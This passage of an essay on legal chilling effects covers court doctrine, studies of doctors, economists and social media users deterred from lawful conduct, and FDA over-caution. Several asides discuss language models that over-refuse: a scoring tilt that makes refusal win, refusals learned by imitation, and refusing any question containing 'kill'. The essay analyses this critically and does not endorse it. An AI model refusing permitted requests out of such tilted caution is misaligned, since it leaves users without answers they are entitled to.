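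Nobody can eliminate the mistakes, and reducing one kind usually produces more of the other, so someone must choose which kind to prefer. Schauer held that wrongly silencing speech is worse, because the First Amendment gives speech a preferred place among the things the law protects. He concluded that courts should design their rules so that more of the mistakes favor the speaker. Criminal courts similarly require proof beyond a reasonable doubt and accept that some guilty people will go free.

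A simple calculation shows how the tilt works. Suppose a court thinks that a statement is unlawful with probability p. Let S be the cost of punishing lawful speech and H the cost of letting unlawful speech go. Punishing has the lower expected cost only if pH > (1 − p)S, which means

p > S/(S + H).

If punishing lawful speech is as bad as leaving unlawful speech unpunished, a court should punish a statement whenever it is more likely unlawful than not. If punishing lawful speech is nine times as bad, the court should punish only when it is more than 90% sure the statement is unlawful. A developer reverses this weighting if it penalizes a harmful answer nine times as heavily as a needless refusal. Refusing then scores better whenever the probability of harm is above 10%.

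The tilt also changes what people say before any case reaches court. It lets cautious speakers say more of what they were already entitled to say, much as the looser official standard reduces overcompliance by Calfee and Craswell's railroad.

*Chill* justifies treating speech differently from other valuable conduct by arguing that speech benefits the public as well as the speaker. When the Court struck down a ban on paying federal employees for outside speeches and articles, it worried that the ban might "deprive us of the work of a future Melville or Hawthorne". But the economic reasoning applies equally to a doctor treating a miscarriage. Yet in Whole Woman's Health v. Jackson (2021), the Court gave no weight to the chilling of doctors by a Texas law that let private citizens sue them over abortions that the Constitution still protected at the time, though *Chill* concedes that there was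 every reason to expect that effect. The special treatment of speech therefore reflects a judgment about its importance more than any evidence that speakers are unusually easy to deter.

### Protecting speakers who make honest mistakes

Courts often tilt the law toward protecting speech through fault requirements, which make liability depend on what the speaker knew or believed. At common law, a publisher was liable for a false and damaging statement however careful it had been. New York Times v. Sullivan (1964) changed this for statements about public officials. The Times had printed an advertisement criticizing the treatment of civil rights demonstrators in Montgomery, Alabama. The advertisement contained small errors, such as the wrong name for a song that student demonstrators sang. A jury awarded the city's police commissioner $500,000. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that an official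 must prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

Alabama already allowed truth as a defense, but a speaker who is right may be unable to prove it. Suppose a newspaper is 90% sure that it could prove a story true, and would owe $500,000 if it failed. Under strict liability, a lawsuit would cost it an average of $50,000, which is more than most stories earn. If the newspaper has to pay only for deliberate or reckless falsehoods, its honest belief should protect it, and its main remaining cost is legal fees. But this rule also protects a newspaper that was merely careless, and the official it wrongly accused gets nothing.

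The U.S. Supreme Court's *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) extended this reasoning to threats. Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of messages to C.W., a musician he had never met, who kept trying to block him. Colorado's courts had asked only whether a reasonable person would find the messages threatening. The Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that the state must also show that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take his words as threats of violence. Justice Elena Kagan explained for the majority that speakers may be unsure whether the law protects their speech, may expect a court to get it wrong, or may fear the legal bills. The recklessness requirement does little to reduce those bills and may increase them, because lawyers can also argue about the speaker's state of mind.

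C.W. stopped walking alone, stopped attending public events and canceled her own performances. Norton (2025) points out in *Fear and Free Speech* that this is lost speech too. Journalists and election officials who receive threats also fall silent, yet the majority described speakers' fears in detail and mentioned the harm to their targets only in general terms. Putting speech first favors the defendant in a libel case, where the plaintiff's interest is reputation, but it doesn't settle a case in which both sides stand to lose speech. In the calculation above, H now includes the concerts and reporting that frightened people give up. If this lowers the ratio of S to H from nine to three, the court needs to be only 75% sure before it punishes.

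Norton, who worked on Colorado's side of the case, favors an objective test centered on the target. She quotes Justice Amy Coney Barrett's dissent on the people a recklessness test may let off: the delusional speaker who doesn't realize he is threatening anyone, the devious one who denies realizing it, and the lucky one who leaves no evidence. She agrees that the law can overreach. During the Vietnam War, a court convicted 18-year-old Robert Watts of threatening the president after he told a laughing crowd that, if the army gave him a rifle, the first man he wanted in his sights was Lyndon Johnson. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the remark was political hyperbole, not a threat. An objective test can recognize hyperbole too, which strengthens Norton's position. But she can't show that such a test would protect more speech than it suppressed, because nobody has counted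 the people who keep quiet on either side.

Kendrick (2013), in *Speech, Intent, and the Chilling Effect*, applies this criticism to fault requirements in general. To justify one, a court has to guess how much lawful speech people would withhold without it and how much of that speech the requirement would bring back. Choosing recklessness over negligence, or knowledge over recklessness, requires comparing small differences in deterrence, and the evidence isn't nearly that precise. Kendrick finds that the existing requirements are inconsistent with one another even as rough guesses. She accepts that chilling may be real and that the law should allow for it, but she objects to treating it as the only reason for choosing one requirement over another.

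This seems right, and it limits what Schauer's argument can do. The argument gives a good reason to favor speakers when a court must risk one mistake or the other. It can't determine how strongly to favor them, because that depends on how much speech people are actually withholding, and judicial opinions contain almost no data on it. (Outside the courts, the scholars Brandice Canes-Wrone and Michael Dorf have tried to measure a chilling effect from abortion laws.)

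Kendrick (2014), in *Free Speech and Guilty Minds*, suggests fairness to the speaker as another basis for fault requirements. Kendrick imagines a citizen at a political rally who says that a council candidate was recently cited for domestic disturbances, having understandably confused him with someone of a similar name. On the chilling account, the citizen deserves punishment, and the law spares her only to avoid frightening others who have true things to say. Kendrick thinks most people would find it unfair to punish her at all, whatever the effect on others. Alexander (2016), in *Free Speech and Speaker's Intent*, replies that a speaker's state of mind matters to free speech only through its chilling effect on other people. The dispute affects what could carry over to language models, because a developer has little reason to change how it scores answers out of fairness to an innocent speaker,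 but a strong reason to do so for the value of the answers that users would otherwise lose.

### Proving that people stayed silent

Courts also disagree about how much evidence of chilling a plaintiff needs. A federal court will hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which requires an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could remedy. The Supreme Court has sometimes, but not always, accepted silence out of fear as enough for standing.

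| Case | What plaintiffs said would deter people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Laird v. Tatum (1972) | Army surveillance of lawful protest groups | No standing |
| Branzburg v. Hayes (1972) | Making reporters name sources to grand juries | Reporters lost; chilling too speculative |
| Meese v. Keene (1987) | Labeling foreign films "political propaganda" | Standing, but the exhibitor lost |
| Arizona Free Enterprise Club v. Bennett (2011) | Extra public money for the opponents of high-spending candidates | Challengers won without proof of chilling |
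| Clapper v. Amnesty International (2013) | Interception of international communications | No standing |
| Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus (2014) | A ban on false statements about candidates | Standing |
| Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta (2021) | Giving California the names of large donors | Challengers won |

In Laird the Court said that a "subjective" chill could not replace a specific present harm or the threat of one, and it repeated this in Clapper. The film exhibitor in Meese was allowed to sue because he gave evidence that showing films with such a label would damage his reputation and his chances of re-election. The Susan B. Anthony List, a political group that had already been threatened with prosecution, was also allowed to sue. One could reconcile the four cases by saying that these two plaintiffs could name a harm they would suffer if they spoke, whereas the others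 feared only that the government was monitoring them.

*Chill* rejects this distinction, because people censor themselves either way. Requiring some outside harm screens out groundless fears, but it also screens out reasonable ones whenever the government keeps the relevant facts secret. The lawyers in Clapper had a duty to protect their clients' confidences and good reason to avoid the telephone, but the government does not tell people whether it has intercepted their calls.

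The justices in *Bonta* disagreed over the evidence needed to win. California required charities to send it the donor information they already gave the federal tax authorities, and it kept the information confidential. Six justices struck the requirement down for every charity in the state because it might deter donors. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the other three, objected that the Court usually made plaintiffs show an actual burden before it required a law to be narrowly drawn, and that these plaintiffs had not shown one for a substantial share of the people affected. *Chill* agrees that the requirement probably would not have deterred most charities or donors, and notes that neither side offered a test for how much chilling is enough.

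In the Arizona case the Court excused the lack of proof by observing that "it is never easy to prove a negative". That is true of every chilling claim, including the ones the Court has dismissed as speculative. The article concludes that the justices accept or reject such claims depending on whether they like the result. It adds that this unpredictability may itself inhibit speech, since people can't tell whether a court will protect them.

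In April 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a religious nonprofit whose donor records New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed. The Court held that the demand was already an injury, because such demands inevitably discourage people from associating with a group. Courts can apparently now presume some chilling when officials ask for donors' names. It is less clear that the ruling helps someone who fears a wiretap or a vague statute.

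*Chill*, which predates that ruling, proposes a general test. A plaintiff would have to show that a government action has deterred their own speech or is likely to, then prove that it would deter a reasonable person in similar circumstances. The government could answer that the law is unlikely to deter speech, or that it serves an important enough interest and is narrow enough to justify doing so. If the government failed, the court would normally strike down the whole law, unless protecting the plaintiff alone would remove most of the chill. Under this test, a court would have recognized the injury to the lawyers in Clapper. The plaintiffs in Murthy v. Missouri (2024), who complained that federal officials had pressured social media companies to remove posts, would still have lost because they could not show that the government had caused the removals.

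The proposal conflicts with Moody v. NetChoice (2024), in which the Court told challengers to consider all of a law's applications and weigh the unconstitutional ones against the constitutional ones. The article replies, persuasively, that no one can list every application of a law, least of all to speech that hasn't happened. But its own test requires a judge or jury to imagine how other people would behave, and it admits that the reasonable-person standard is indefinite. The test's advantage is that both sides would argue openly about behavior and could bring evidence.

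They might be arguing about the wrong kind of behavior, however. In *Understanding Chilling Effects*, Penney (2022) calls the conventional view narrow and empirically weak. He thinks Schauer's account, in which speakers calculate their risk of a penalty, owes too much to the economics fashionable in law schools in the 1970s. He argues that chilling is mostly conformity, in which people speak and act in line with what they take to be the social norm. A professor who had taken Washington's oath might keep lecturing about the Supreme Court but become more respectful, and the students would lose something even though the professor had not fallen silent.

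Penney's account explains more easily than Schauer's why surveillance inhibits people whom nobody intends to prosecute. It also suggests that the legal remedies are less dependable. A change from negligence to recklessness matters to a publisher whose lawyers estimate the odds of liability, and a safe harbor that lists what is allowed might matter too, but someone who copies colleagues' caution may never hear of either. A language model that learned to refuse from examples of refusals resembles this person more than the publisher. On Schauer's account, self-censorship should rise and fall with the size and likelihood of the penalty, whereas on Penney's it should depend more on what other people seem to be doing and could outlast the law that started it.

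## Measured effects of legal threats on lawful behavior

Schauer and Penney both assume that people give up lawful conduct under threat, though they disagree about why. Researchers have tested that assumption on doctors, economists and social media users, among others. Isolating the effect of vagueness is harder because it requires two groups that face the same penalty and the same chance of detection, one under a clear limit and the other under an unclear one. Most studies instead compare people before and after a new threat, or people who are more and less exposed to it, so they measure the combined effect of the penalty, the risk of detection and any doubt about the limit.

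### Lawful abortions just before a cutoff

Until 2022, the US Constitution protected abortion up to viability, the point at about 24 weeks when a fetus can survive outside the womb. Many states banned abortions after viability or after a fixed number of weeks, and as of 2015 the earliest cutoff was 20 weeks. In *Measuring the Chilling Effect*, Canes-Wrone and Dorf (2015) studied how these laws affected abortions in weeks 16 to 20, which were legal under all of them. If people responded only to what the law forbade, the share of abortions in those weeks should have risen, because some women would have had abortions earlier to meet the cutoff and the total would have included fewer later abortions.

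Canes-Wrone and Dorf found that when a state adopted a restriction, the share of its abortions performed in weeks 16 to 20 fell by 0.7 percentage points. They used federal data from 45 states to compare each state with itself before and after it passed a law, and adjusted for national trends, the number of abortion providers and public opinion. For a state with 400 abortions a year in those weeks, their estimates imply about 80 fewer. The number of earlier abortions did not rise significantly, so the women affected had apparently not just had abortions sooner, but had either gone to another state or stayed pregnant.

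Only eight states changed their laws during the study, so the result depends on what else happened in those states. The statistical model also treats a state's figures in successive years as independent after adjustment. Abortion figures tend to change slowly, so the margin of error is probably wider than reported. To check whether publicity explained the drop, Canes-Wrone and Dorf looked at failed referendums and at laws that courts had blocked. The drop in those cases was about half as large as the main drop and statistically indistinguishable from zero, but with only 12 cases, this is weak evidence that publicity wasn't the cause. The data also don't distinguish doctors who declined to act from patients who didn't ask.

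The study contains one comparison between a clearer limit, such as 24 weeks, and a vaguer one, "viability", which is a matter of medical judgment. If vagueness caused the chill, the viability laws should have produced more of it. The fixed limits were associated with a drop of 0.9 points and the viability laws with a drop of 0.6, a difference well within the margin of error. The estimates are too rough to show that vagueness made no difference, but they give no sign that it made the chill worse. Fixed limits also leave some uncertainty in practice. Ultrasound dating is imprecise, and a patient may know better than her doctor when the pregnancy began, so a doctor who knows the law perfectly can still be unsure whether a patient at 19 weeks is within the limit.

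### Hospital care under the medical exceptions

In 2022 the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, and many disputes moved to the medical exceptions in state bans. The Texas exception applied when, in a doctor's "reasonable medical judgment", the patient risked death or "substantial impairment of a major bodily function". Many doctors found this wording vague, and the maximum penalty for an unlawful abortion was life in prison, according to The Texas Tribune's *Five abortions a month* (2024).

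The most telling medical evidence concerns patients whose waters break before 22 weeks. The fetus is then unlikely to survive, and the mother's risk of infection grows as she waits. Ghafir, Fahl and colleagues (2025), in *The Frequency and Severity of Complications after Previable PROM in Texas following SB8*, examined the records of 166 such patients at three Houston hospitals. The dividing date was September 1, 2021, when the Texas law allowing private lawsuits over abortions, known as SB8, took effect. (The criminal ban followed in 2022.)

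| | Before SB8 (97 patients) | After SB8 (69 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate delivery for this reason alone | 49% | None |
| Median time from rupture to delivery | 1 day | 6 days |
| Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection | 6.2% | 31.9% |
| Intensive care, transfusion or sepsis | 20.6% | 37.7% |

In the journal version of the study, Gutierrez, Stafford and their coauthors describe the change in practice behind these numbers. Before SB8, doctors offered every such patient without complications a choice between ending the pregnancy and waiting. Afterward, they offered to end the pregnancy only once the womb was infected or the patient was bleeding seriously.

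The sepsis figures rest on six cases before the law and 22 after it, and the study has no comparison group outside Texas, so something else could have raised infection rates in those years. The drop in immediate delivery from half of patients to none is much harder to explain another way. An earlier study, which *Slow Harm After Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* summarizes, found serious illness in 57% of patients who had to wait at two Texas hospitals, compared with 33% of patients who chose immediate termination in states without such laws.

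Withholding care counts as overcompliance only if the care was lawful, and the care these doctors withheld probably was. *Why hospital policies matter in states that ban abortion*, a ProPublica article republished by East County Magazine, reports that the Texas Supreme Court has since said doctors may end a pregnancy in these cases even when no emergency is imminent. Doctors in 2021 had no such ruling to rely on.

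Hospitals also interpreted the same law differently. ProPublica found that major hospitals in Dallas let doctors decide whether to offer abortions in high-risk miscarriages, while most in Houston did not, and that women in Houston fared far worse. This comparison comes closest to a test that holds the statute and its penalties fixed, and it suggests that much of the harm came from how each hospital handled its doubts about the law. A clear rule would have made such differences less likely. But patients and local prosecutors may differ between the cities, and a cautious hospital might have stayed cautious under a clearer law with the same prison terms.

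ProPublica (2025) examined billing records from every hospitalization statewide for pregnancy loss between the start of the second trimester and 22 weeks. The sepsis rate was fairly steady before the ban and rose by more than 50% after it. The records don't show the reasons for any delay in care, so the statewide figure is most useful as a check on the Houston study.

*US Abortion Bans and Pregnancy-Associated Mortality* (Abraha, Buzas and colleagues, 2026) examined 12,993 pregnancy-associated deaths from 2018 to 2023 and found no significant increase in states with bans, either overall or in any single state. This is consistent with the sepsis findings, because most patients survive sepsis and a few additional deaths from delayed miscarriage care would not show up in a total that includes deaths from unrelated causes. The result is evidence against the claim that the bans quickly caused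 a large rise in deaths.

Caution may also have spread to care that abortion bans do not usually cover. In an ectopic pregnancy, the embryo implants outside the uterus and can kill the mother, and treating it is not an abortion under Texas law. *Preliminary Post-Dobbs Trends in Emergency Department Use for Early Pregnancy Complications* cites a national survey in which 24% of emergency physicians in restrictive states reported delays in managing known or suspected ectopic pregnancies. The delays were self-reported, and the survey had no baseline from before the bans.

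### Texas's attempt to clarify its exception

The Life of the Mother Act, the 2025 amendment under which a risk need not be imminent, comes close to an experiment on vagueness alone, because it clarified the exception without reducing the prison sentence. According to training slides in the Texas Medical Board's *Texas Abortion Law*, the state must now also prove that no reasonable doctor would have performed the abortion. The first of the slides' nine cases is a patient at 18 weeks whose waters have broken and who shows no sign of infection. The Houston hospitals used to wait in this situation, but the board says the law gives no reason to delay.

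No one has yet published data showing whether doctors now act sooner. The 2026 reports consist of interviews, and most of the doctors interviewed are skeptical. ProPublica noted that the training omits chronic conditions such as heart disease and high blood pressure, which may make a pregnancy dangerous long before there is a crisis. The maximum sentence is still 99 years in prison. Damla Karsan, a Houston obstetrician, welcomed the guidance but said that having to defend a decision was still scary. In 2023, she argued that her patient Kate Cox qualified for an abortion. A lower court agreed, but the attorney general appealed, and the state's Supreme Court ruled that Karsan hadn't done enough to show that Cox's life was at risk. In Reporting Texas' *New Texas Abortion Guidance Aims to Clarify the Law, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), the lawyer Blake Rocap predicted that doctors would put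 avoiding risk ahead of relying on a legal defense.

Supporters of the ban reply that the exception was always clear enough and that some doctors misunderstood it. Texas Alliance for Life (2025), an anti-abortion group, cites state reports of 203 abortions under the exception through April 2025, none of which led to a prosecution, lawsuit or sanction. The group had earlier reported 157 through December 2024. If both counts are complete, doctors performed about five a month in the first 30 months and between 11 and 12 a month in the next four, before the 2025 law was enacted. Late reports could explain part of the increase. It could also reflect the gradual relaxation that Raskolnikov describes, in which each unchallenged case makes lawyers more willing to approve the next. Anyone who attributes a later increase to the 2025 law will have to show that the increase wasn't already under way.

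Even a marked change in practice would be hard to attribute to clearer wording alone, because the new burden of proof also makes conviction less likely. Texas has also begun to penalize doctors for doing too little. *Texas Medical Board Sanctions Three Doctors for Delayed Care* (Surana and Presser, 2026) reported that in April 2026 the board disciplined three doctors over delayed or inadequate care of two pregnant patients who died, and ordered the doctors to complete extra training. Texas Alliance for Life (2026) welcomed the decision, but extra training is a far lighter penalty than a possible 99 years in prison.

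### Doctors whose patients could not sue

Malpractice law usually makes doctors liable for providing too little care, so a doctor who fears a lawsuit may order a scan that is unlikely to reveal anything. This habit is known as defensive medicine, and measuring it requires a comparison with patients who can't sue. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) identified such patients in the US military. Active-duty personnel could not sue over negligent care at military hospitals, but their family members treated there could, as could everyone treated at civilian hospitals.

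Frakes and Gruber also used the closure of hospitals on military bases, which forced patients into civilian care, because soldiers differ from their families and people who choose a military hospital differ from those who don't. They estimate that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital stays by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients, though they call the evidence "suggestive". In an interview, *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, they said that much of the saving appeared to come from fewer diagnostic tests. Active-duty patients are mostly young and fit, so the 5% figure might not hold for the elderly patients who account for much of civilian spending.

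This is evidence of overcompliance in the strict sense, because the extra care cost money and had no detectable benefit. The negligence standard is vague, but the result is not evidence about the effect of vagueness. Immunity removes the whole legal threat, so the 5% includes any precautions doctors would take even under a perfectly clear rule.

Fear of liability can also lead doctors to treat less. *Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices*, a companion study with the same design, found that immunity from liability increased cesareans and the intensity of treatment in childbirth. A cesarean can itself injure the patient, so a doctor who fears a lawsuit may have reason to avoid the operation. The threat of lawsuits was making doctors do less, whether the operations it prevented were useful or needless.

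### A published list of words

In February 2025 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and other federal agencies began checking research documents and grant applications for words the administration disliked, such as "diversity", "transgender" and "climate change". By January 2026 the NSF had canceled or suspended 1,996 grants. *Science under Threat?* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) tested whether this affected research that the agencies did not control. It used 14,412 working papers from 2020 to 2025, which economists had circulated before peer review through two large research networks. It compared US universities that get an above-median share of their research money from the NSF with those that depend on it less.

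Many of the flagged words have innocent meanings in economics, such as "equity" for shares in a company and "bias" for a statistical error. Rohner and colleagues therefore had a language model read each abstract and classify whether a flagged word concerned gender, race, the environment, economic inequality or something else. In 2025, the proportion of papers that used a flagged word about gender, race or the environment fell by 7.5 percentage points at the NSF-reliant universities relative to the others. This drop is about half the usual level of 15%.

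When Rohner and colleagues dropped every paper that acknowledged NSF funding, a simpler version of the estimate barely changed, from 7.1 points to 7.3, so the effect did not come from researchers protecting a current grant. Economists still changed what they wrote in papers without NSF money, presumably because they were thinking of later applications or their university's budget. Using British universities as the comparison group gave similar results, though some comparisons were less precise.

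The numbers are smaller than the size of the collection suggests. The NSF-reliant group produced about 270 papers a year, so a 7.5-point fall amounts to some 20 papers. The result also weakens when each author is compared only with their own earlier work:

| Flagged words in the abstract | Change across papers | Change within authors |
|---|---|---|
| About gender, race or the environment | −7.5 points (p = 0.003) | −4.6 points (p = 0.059) |
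| In any sense | −3.7 points (p = 0.318) | −6.2 points (p = 0.072) |

(The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the list had no effect.)

Economists seem to have kept using the flagged words in innocent ways. Use of the words hardly changed in the "economic inequality" and "other" categories. This test is imprecise because the language model had no separate category for finance or statistics, so a paper on equity markets had to go into one of those two. The 6.2-point fall within authors is also larger than one would expect if only the sensitive uses had declined. Still, the best interpretation is that economists avoided certain subjects and kept using the words elsewhere, unlike a language model that refuses any question containing the word "kill".

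Nobody could have obeyed the published list literally, even though a list is the clearest kind of rule. It included "political", "status", "barrier" and "historically", and the average paper contains more than 80 flagged terms. Economists had to work out for themselves which uses would cause trouble, so the list served mainly as a clue to an unwritten standard. They also had to guess at the penalty, because the restrictions applied to grants and didn't cover working papers. The study therefore shows that writing a rule down removes little doubt when the rule covers far more than anyone could enforce, not that clear rules chill as much as vague standards.

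Alternatively, some economists may have stressed these subjects to please funders and stopped when that incentive was removed. Marginal Revolution's *A natural experiment in economics*, a blog post on the paper, attributes the results to some self-censorship but also to "a lot" of this effect. Rohner and colleagues acknowledge that they can measure only the change, not how freely people wrote before it. Under either explanation, the prospect of money changed what researchers published, but the list suppressed work they would have preferred to do only if they were self-censoring.

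### Threats and speech online

A 2020 Turkish law required social media companies to open local offices and hand over user data when the government asked. It affected users mainly by raising the chance that the government would identify them. In *Legal Threats and Online Dissent*, Magesan, Morales and Muço (2026) followed more than 700 Twitter users and 7 million posts. They compared people who had publicly criticized the law when the government announced it with groups the law was unlikely to affect, such as celebrities. After the law took effect, the critics and political exiles posted 15% to 20% less, even though the platforms had met few of their new obligations.

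Celebrities are an imperfect comparison group because the critics were included for speaking out at a heated moment, and some of them would probably have quieted down anyway. The effect faded in the long run, which Magesan and colleagues attribute to the lack of visible enforcement. This fits Schauer's account, in which speakers estimate their risk and revise the estimate, better than the idea that silence becomes a norm and outlasts its cause. The study doesn't test the effect of vagueness, since the law changed the risk of exposure but did not change the limits on speech.

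Only one of these studies is a randomized experiment, and it involves no legal threat. In *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, Festic, Büchi and colleagues (2026) sent 827 Swiss internet users 19 prompts over six weeks. Each prompt contained a notification and a news article on a sensitive topic, and whether this material mentioned the collection of personal data was random. For example, one article covered new abortion bans in the United States, while its counterpart described women deleting period-tracking apps because of the bans.

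After reading articles about data collection, people felt less comfortable sharing an opinion on the topic, by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. The odds that they felt comfortable searching for information fell by 13%, and the odds that they would answer a personal question fell by 23%. Because the study was randomized, the articles very likely caused these changes. A feeling of surveillance is a less certain cause, because the articles raised participants' sense of being watched by only 0.04 points on a similar scale. A story about deleted health apps might instead make the subject seem more dangerous. The effects didn't clearly build up with repeated exposure. People who happened to receive more of the data-collection prompts were less comfortable searching, but not significantly less comfortable sharing opinions or personal details. Most of the answers concern how people felt, which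 may differ from what they do.

Some studies of real laws have found little chilling effect. In a review of earlier work, Festic and colleagues describe a study of more than 7 million comments on German Facebook pages. The share of comments deleted rose slightly in the two months after a law against online hate speech took effect, but the study found no other sign that users censored themselves. The review also cites a survey of 504 Hong Kong residents before and after the national security law. Opponents of the government feared the law more, but this fear was associated with greater care about privacy and more political activity. However, people who still answer a political survey under such a law may be unusually bold.

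A restriction can even increase speech if it protects people from messages that would frighten them into silence, like those Billy Counterman sent C.W. Danielle Citron and Jonathon Penney tested this in 2019 by asking nearly 1,300 American adults how a law against online harassment would affect them. Most said it would make no difference or make them more likely to speak and take part online, and the encouraging effect was strongest among women, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *How Online Harms Regulation Empower Speech and Engagement*. But the respondents were predicting their own behavior under a law described in a survey, and few would have pictured themselves as its targets. A fair count of the law's effects would include both the people it emboldened and those who, like the speakers Justice Kagan worried about, feared that a court would mistake their words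 for harassment.

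## Drug approval and the hidden costs of caution

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new drugs in the United States. Its officials risk public blame for approving a bad drug, though not prison, which a Texas doctor might face for performing an unlawful abortion. Critics have argued since the 1970s that the risk of blame makes the agency too cautious.

### Whose deaths people notice

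If the FDA approves a drug that causes liver failure in some patients, their families can testify before Congress and journalists can find out who signed the approval. The victims of delay are much harder to identify. Suppose that 100,000 people survive a heart attack each year, that 10% of them die within the next year, and that a new drug would cut this to 8%. Delaying the drug by a year would then lead to 2,000 additional deaths. But these would be among 10,000 deaths in total, and the families, most of whom have never heard of the drug, can't tell whether it would have saved their relative.

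Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, complained that he could not find a single congressional investigation of the agency's failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticizing its approvals were too frequent to count.

This imbalance can distort decisions even when an official knows exactly what the law requires. Suppose bad approvals and wrongful rejections do equal harm, but the public blames officials for every bad approval and only one in ten wrongful rejections. By the same arithmetic as for punishing speech, officials who want to minimize blame will approve a drug only when its chance of being bad is below about 9%, instead of the 50% threshold that would minimize harm.

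Patients sometimes make the harm of delay visible. AIDS activists demonstrated outside the FDA's headquarters in 1988, and in 1992 the agency created accelerated approval, which lets companies sell a drug based on an early sign, such as a shrinking tumor, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. *The FDA keeps breaking its word to dying patients* (Cover, 2026), an opinion article, accused the agency of stalling treatments for rare diseases. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter found in 2002 that the FDA approved drugs faster when the disease had wealthy patient organizations and more press coverage. Reviewers apparently respond to visible victims, whether they were harmed by a bad drug or by the delay of a good one, and this does little to help people whose disease has no lobby.

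### Peltzman's estimate

Around 1960 thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. It also ended a rule under which an application took effect automatically if the FDA didn't object in time. The FDA had already kept thalidomide off the American market under the older law.

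In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known attempt to measure the losses caused by the 1962 law. Companies introduced about 42 new chemical entities (drugs based on a single compound that nobody had sold before) a year between 1951 and 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman fitted a statistical model to the earlier years, relating the number of new drugs to the size of the prescription market, and used it to project how many would have appeared without the law. The projection stayed close to the old level, and he attributed the gap between it and the actual number to the law.

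Peltzman valued the missing drugs by their consumer surplus, the difference between the most buyers would pay and the price. Someone willing to pay $10 for a $6 prescription gains $4. He weighed these losses against the money that patients no longer wasted on useless drugs. If useless drugs had been common, he reasoned, doctors would have abandoned many new drugs after trying them, and expert buyers such as hospitals would have avoided them. He found little evidence that useless drugs were common before the law or much rarer after it. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic profile, put the law's net cost at $300 million to $400 million a year and said the law had doubled the cost of developing a drug. The profile described the loss as preventable sickness and death, but Peltzman had inferred it from what people paid for drugs, not from medical records.

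The economist Milton Friedman publicized the findings in Newsweek, but a 1977 essay republished by the Cato Institute described policymakers' reception of such evaluations as "exceedingly chilly". Economists also took up the argument, starting with a comment by McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*.

The estimate has several weaknesses. Peltzman assumed that the old relationship between sales and discoveries would have continued, but chemists may have been running out of easy discoveries, and thalidomide would have frightened companies and doctors regardless of the law. Economists later found that drug research had also become less productive in Britain, though the decline was steeper in the United States. Development costs also rose by far more than the doubling Peltzman attributed to the law. A Cato Institute article gives an estimate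 of $24 million per drug by 1976, 10 to 20 times the figure for the early 1960s. Stricter enforcement might explain some of that increase, but probably not all.

Demand is also an awkward measure of benefit, because the doctor chooses the drug, the patient pays, and neither may know whether it works, which is why the law required proof. The FDA's review of drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 eventually found more than 1,000 of about 3,400 products ineffective, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that useless drugs were rare. Peltzman probably showed that the law delayed or prevented some valuable drugs, but his estimate of its net effect is much less certain.

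*Peltzman Revisited*, a more recent working paper, applies the same kind of accounting to two occasions when the FDA loosened its requirements. After 2017, easier entry for generic drugs lowered prices, and the gain to consumers outweighed the loss from weaker incentives to invent new drugs. The accelerated approval of Covid vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits". These results show that faster approval can have large benefits, but a vaccine in a pandemic is about the most favorable case for it.

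### How strict should approval be?

In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015), Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated how much risk of a false approval the FDA should accept for each disease. In a typical trial, half the patients get the drug and half get a placebo or an existing treatment. Statisticians turn the difference between the two groups into a score, and the drug passes if its score exceeds a cutoff, usually 1.96. An ineffective drug would exceed that cutoff by luck 2.5% of the time. A lower cutoff lets through more drugs, both effective and ineffective.

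The best cutoff depends on what each mistake costs. Montazerhodjat and Lo measured the cost of rejecting an effective drug by the severity of the disease, on a scale from 0 to 1, using national data on deaths and disability. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. They applied the same formula to the side effects of medical treatment in general, which gave 0.07 as the cost of approving an ineffective drug. They also counted harm during the trial, including the delay from recruiting more patients, and assumed that a new drug has an even chance of working. The best cutoff is then

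cutoff = d/2 − ln(R)/d,

where R is the cost of a wrongful rejection divided by the cost of a wrongful approval, and d is the average score of an effective drug, which increases with the size of the trial.

For pancreatic cancer, R is about 10. The best trial has 1,027 patients in each group, so d is about 2.83. The cutoff is 1.42 − 0.83 = 0.59, and an ineffective drug would exceed it 27.9% of the time. For prostate cancer, R is about 0.7 and the best trial is much larger, so d is about 4.34. The cutoff is 2.17 + 0.08 = 2.25, which an ineffective drug would exceed 1.2% of the time.

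| Disease | Severity | Patients in each group | Ineffective drugs approved | Effective drugs approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% | 98.8% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% | 98.7% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 1,633 | 8.1% | 98.5% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% | 98.2% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% | 98.2% |
| Conventional trial | any | 1,345 | 2.5% | 90.0% |

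By this measure the usual standard is too strict for 20 of the 25 deadly diseases in the study and too lenient for the other five, which include breast cancer and chronic kidney disease. In the journal version of the paper, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) gave ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

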